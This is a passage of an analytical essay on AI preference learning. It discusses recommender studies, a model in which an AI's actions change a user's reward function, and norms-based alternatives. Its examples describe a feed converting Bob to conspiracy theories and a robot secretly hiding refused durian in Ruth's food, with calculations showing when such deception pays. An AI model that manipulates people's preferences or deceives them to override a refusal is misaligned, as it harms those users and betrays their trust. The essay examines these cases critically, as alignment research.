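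*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with one that engineers kept improving, across more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days. The improvements increased viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, the opposite of what we should see if better algorithms worked by pushing everyone towards the same tastes. Each viewer might still have become more predictable within a niche. The researchers, all Netflix employees, did not measure this.

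Even a large change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to remind people to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo explains that people's reactions revealed a strong demand for the campaign's content, which the algorithm then learned to exploit. If so, the algorithm found an existing preference, but the company might have seen the same rise if the campaign had created one. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues more generally that it is hard to know whether a system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

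Russell's claim remains a plausible hypothesis, which researchers could test more directly by assigning people to different feeds for several months, then showing everyone the same random selection of posts. If he is right, a model should predict clicks more accurately for people who had the click-maximising feed than for the others.

### Rewards that a machine can influence

Most methods for learning preferences assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the machine's action can change the person as well as the world:

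$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the machine's action, and $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind, which determines their reward function at that moment. The same event can now receive different scores under different values of $\theta$.

Their example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and would score each showing at −100. One showing converts him, after which he scores each at +100. Suppose the feed has ten chances to show him one, and doing nothing scores zero.

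| Whose preferences count | Show one every time | Never show one |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

A machine that judges each outcome by Bob's preferences at that moment accepts one loss of 100 in return for nine gains of 100. Converting him is worthwhile if the machine has at least three chances. Russell, who also co-wrote this paper, said in his book that machines should serve people's current preferences, but the first row shows that this rule can reward a machine for changing those preferences.

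Following Bob's original preferences protects him here, but it would not if he already believed the theories when the machine arrived. The machine would then keep drawing him back whenever he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him even after he came to regret it.

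Stopping the machine from planning ahead is not enough either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted machine has a stronger incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the machine too cautious. The most cautious objective permits a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

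Bob's scores would also fit an acquired taste. If the feed had offered him bitter beer, which he disliked at first and then loved, few people would object. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The scores do not record whether Bob knew what was happening or agreed to it, so a designer has to add those facts separately.

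### Why no order of tasting is neutral

Suppose Ruth has never eaten bitter melon or okra, and whichever she tastes first will become her lasting favourite. If a robot serves her both to find out which she prefers, her answer will be sincere and stable, but the robot will have determined it by choosing which to serve first.

Putting both foods on one plate does not help, because Ruth still has to take a first bite of one of them. If the robot serves neither, a friend or a supermarket display will determine which she tries first. Ruth could choose the order herself, but she would not be choosing between two future tastes unless she knew that the order affects which one she develops.

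Tossing a coin to decide the order would be fair to the two vegetables, but the order would still determine what Ruth will like. Before the toss, she has no reason to expect a push towards either vegetable, so the procedure counts as preference-neutral in Russell's sense. The 2022 simulation similarly treated the way preferences would drift under random recommendations as their natural course.

A defender of inference can reply that instructions have the same problem. If a robot waits for orders, Ruth's tastes are still shaped by whatever she happened to meet first, and any question it asks must still put one option before the other. This seems right, so influence alone is no reason to go back to instructions. The reply is less convincing when the robot benefits from the preferences it creates, as it would if its maker scored it on how easily it satisfied her. The strength of the objection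 also depends on how often the order fixes the taste, which the two-group test for bitter melon could measure.

### Durian in the fruit salad

Even a robot that discovers Ruth's tastes without changing them may do so in ways she has not agreed to. Russell's story about a woman who loves durian after someone slips it into her fruit salad shows that people can refuse something because they wrongly guess they would dislike it. He does not recommend that robots secretly give people food they have refused, but a robot might do so if its only aim were to satisfy their preferences.

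If a genetic test made the robot in the 20-dessert example 95% sure that Ruth would love durian, hiding some in her fruit salad and then acting on the result would be worth about 151 points more than never serving it. Her instruction never to serve durian would not change that figure if the robot already knew she was guessing. If its designers subtracted 100 points for deceiving her, the robot would still do it. A penalty of 200 would stop it with 20 desserts ahead of her, but not with 50, because the expected gain would then be 379.

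With a penalty of this kind, the robot may override Ruth's refusal whenever it expects her to be pleased enough. A binding refusal would rule out the act however much pleasure the robot expected. The robot loses less under this rule than it may seem to, because it can still ask. If Ruth agrees to a spoonful, it gets the same information without deceiving her. Hiding the durian has an advantage over asking only if she would have said no, which is when her consent matters most.

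Her delight afterwards is good evidence that she likes durian, but it does not mean she consented to trying it, since Bob would also approve of what the feed had done to him. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot understand why they have the preferences it gives them. The woman in Russell's story could understand hers if someone told her about the fruit salad, but she would still have had no say in whether to try durian.

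It is also unclear what "pleased" means. Russell describes an experiment by Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion did the same and then kept it in for another 30 seconds at 15°C. The longer version contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more, yet most people chose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst moment and the end, and mostly ignore the duration. A robot that minimized total discomfort, added up second by second, would overrule their choice. Russell thinks this would be absurd in ordinary life. If someone has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, nobody should make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure were higher for Coke.

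A refusal doesn't have to end the conversation. If Ruth refuses durian because she thinks it contains nuts, the robot should tell her it doesn't. If she has never tried it, the robot can mention that once, but asking every evening until she gives in would be another way of overriding her.

Refusals are harder to interpret when a person later contradicts them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Because he had foreseen those pleas, the sailors had good reason to hold him to his earlier wish. Alice's first request also covers her second, but she may have changed her mind after thinking it over, whereas the Sirens had bewitched Ulysses. A robot could ask her at the outset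 what would count as a real change of mind, such as repeating the request the next morning.

### What constant observation costs

To infer what Ruth wants, a robot has to watch her, and it will see much that has nothing to do with the task. A camera that records which desserts she finishes also records her pills, her arguments on the phone, and visitors who have not agreed to be recorded. If Ruth knows the robot is counting biscuits, she may eat fewer in front of it, which leaves her less comfortable at home and gives the robot worse evidence of what she wants.

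Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a passage in which Russell imagines a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell says this is not too much to ask, because Facebook already maintains more than two billion individual profiles. The comparison is a fair answer to doubts about feasibility, but it will not reassure someone worried about privacy.

Protecting people from influence may require observing them even more. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested a method that predicts how a recommender would shift people's preferences, but it learns from long records of what people saw and chose.

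The best reply to the privacy objection is that a robot often needs very little information. It can identify Ruth's favourite among 16 desserts with four well-chosen yes-or-no questions, if she has tried them all and knows what she likes. For a new dessert, it could ask her afterwards whether she enjoyed it. Questions interrupt people, but unlike a camera, they let Ruth decide what to reveal. When the robot has to watch her, for example to learn how she arranges a kitchen, it could keep the rule it learns and delete the recording. That objection is therefore strong against watching everything in case it proves useful, but weaker against inference from answers and corrections she chooses to give.

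### Norms in place of preferences

Rules about consent and privacy do not come from predicting what Ruth would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more generally that preferences are the wrong target for AI. They criticise four assumptions that they find in much of the field:

1. People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a reward function can represent those preferences.
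2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a single number leaves out. Suppose Ruth refuses veal because she thinks it is cruel, and liver because she dislikes the taste. A robot might score both at −5 and would then buy either one if everything else in the shop became expensive enough. But Ruth might accept liver to save money and still refuse veal at any price.

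They propose that a system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated with the help of everyone who has a stake in the system. A tool with a narrow task would follow norms for that task, while a general assistant would do what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would not hide durian in someone's food, however much it expected her to like it, and would not need a numerical penalty to prevent this.

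Russell has an answer to the worry that designers will impose their own values on everyone. Gardels reports his view that trying to put values into machines is a mistake, because it is so hard to get them right. A machine that learns each person's preferences would automatically reflect the variety of what people want. Where those preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether that is a machine, a company or the United Nations. This answer does not address the veal example, or preferences that change while the machine is serving them.

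A robot that follows norms would still need to infer some preferences, though. Norms for household robots don't cover whether Ruth likes bitter melon or minds a noisy vacuum cleaner, and a good assistant would try to find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing off against another, and choosing desserts is probably such a task. Their proposal is most useful for settling how a robot may learn and what it may do with its conclusions, but it doesn't settle who would negotiate the norms or what would happen if the negotiators disagreed.

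### Looking after how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how AI affects the way people form preferences. They think people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, all of which change through interaction. The way a system presents options therefore influences people too, even if its decisions are sound. They propose five constraints on any system that tries to improve someone's life.

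| Constraint | What it requires | Example for Ruth's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Do not set a person's wants against her goals and values | Do not offer cake every night while she is trying to eat less |
| Reflective endorsement | Act so that she will still approve when she looks back | Do not fill her evenings with videos she will regret watching |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far the system shifts her preferences | Do not turn her into a different kind of eater within a month |
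| Epistemic integrity | Do not add to factual errors that affect what she wants | Do not exaggerate the health benefits of melon |
| Empowerment | When unsure what she wants, keep her options open | Store her old books instead of giving them away |

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, who approves of his conversion once it is complete. That task falls mainly to bounded influence, which compares the person's expected preferences with the system to what they would have been under some baseline. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two at time $t$, the total must stay within a budget $B$:

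$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B$$

A second limit applies to the gap at each moment.

Suppose Ruth would rate bitter food at 3 out of 10 without the robot, but comes to rate it at 4 after the robot introduces her to melon. The gap between the two ratings is 1 every month, so it adds up to 12 after a year and 24 after two. With a budget of 20, the robot exceeds its limit during the second year, although her taste has not changed since the first month. This kind of budget penalises any lasting change, including one she is glad of. Designers could avoid this by counting only new shifts each month.

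Choosing a baseline is harder, because no baseline is neutral, just as no order of tasting is. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, and admit that comparison with no intervention would be wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. They also leave open how to measure the layers of preference and how large the budgets should be. Their paper is more a list of decisions for designers than a method they could use now. Its most practical suggestion is that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion robot would face stricter ones than a dishwasher.

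### When language models understand what people mean

The last objection is that instructions no longer fail as badly as Russell's examples suggest. His coffee robot walked two hundred miles because it took an order literally. People can expect a current language model to interpret a request for coffee as ruling out a ten-day trip. If a machine interprets vague instructions as a sensible person would, designers may not need it to study each owner.

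This partly supports Russell, since a language model that infers what the speaker probably wants, beyond the literal words, is already treating the instruction as evidence. But the rest of its evidence comes mostly from what it has learned about people in general, while the robots in earlier sections learned from one person's choices, corrections and habits.

For unstated preferences, the objection is often right. Almost everyone wants the robot to avoid hurting the cat and to leave a half-finished jigsaw alone, and a capable model needs no demonstrations to know this. General knowledge helps much less with personal habits. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could guess most of the rules about placing and handling things without seeing any demonstrations, but few of the rules about the order of jobs. Better models will guess more of these. But if half of all people wash the pans first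 and half wash them last, a robot with perfect knowledge of people in general still has only an even chance of guessing right, so it has to ask the person it works for or watch them.

Understanding an instruction perfectly is not enough when a preference is undiscovered, because the person giving the instruction does not know the answer either. Ruth cannot tell a robot whether she likes durian before she has tried it. If she loves strong cheese, and people who do are more likely to enjoy durian, a model might raise its estimate of the chance that she will like it from 0.3 to 0.5 and suggest a spoonful. But only tasting it can show whether she does, and people may be tempted to skip the tasting when a model is very good at guessing what they mean.

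A model that fluently explains what people want could do the most harm when their preferences are constructed. If Ruth says "sort out the bookcase" and has no preference, even a hidden one, about the order of the books, the model may arrange them by subject because most people would, explain why that suits her, and leave her convinced that she had wanted it all along. Little is at stake with a bookcase, and she may be happy with the result. But if she asks for help deciding whether to move closer to her children, a ready-made account of what she really wants could settle the question before she has begun to think about it. A better assistant would tell her that she seems undecided and offer her more than one way of looking at the choice.
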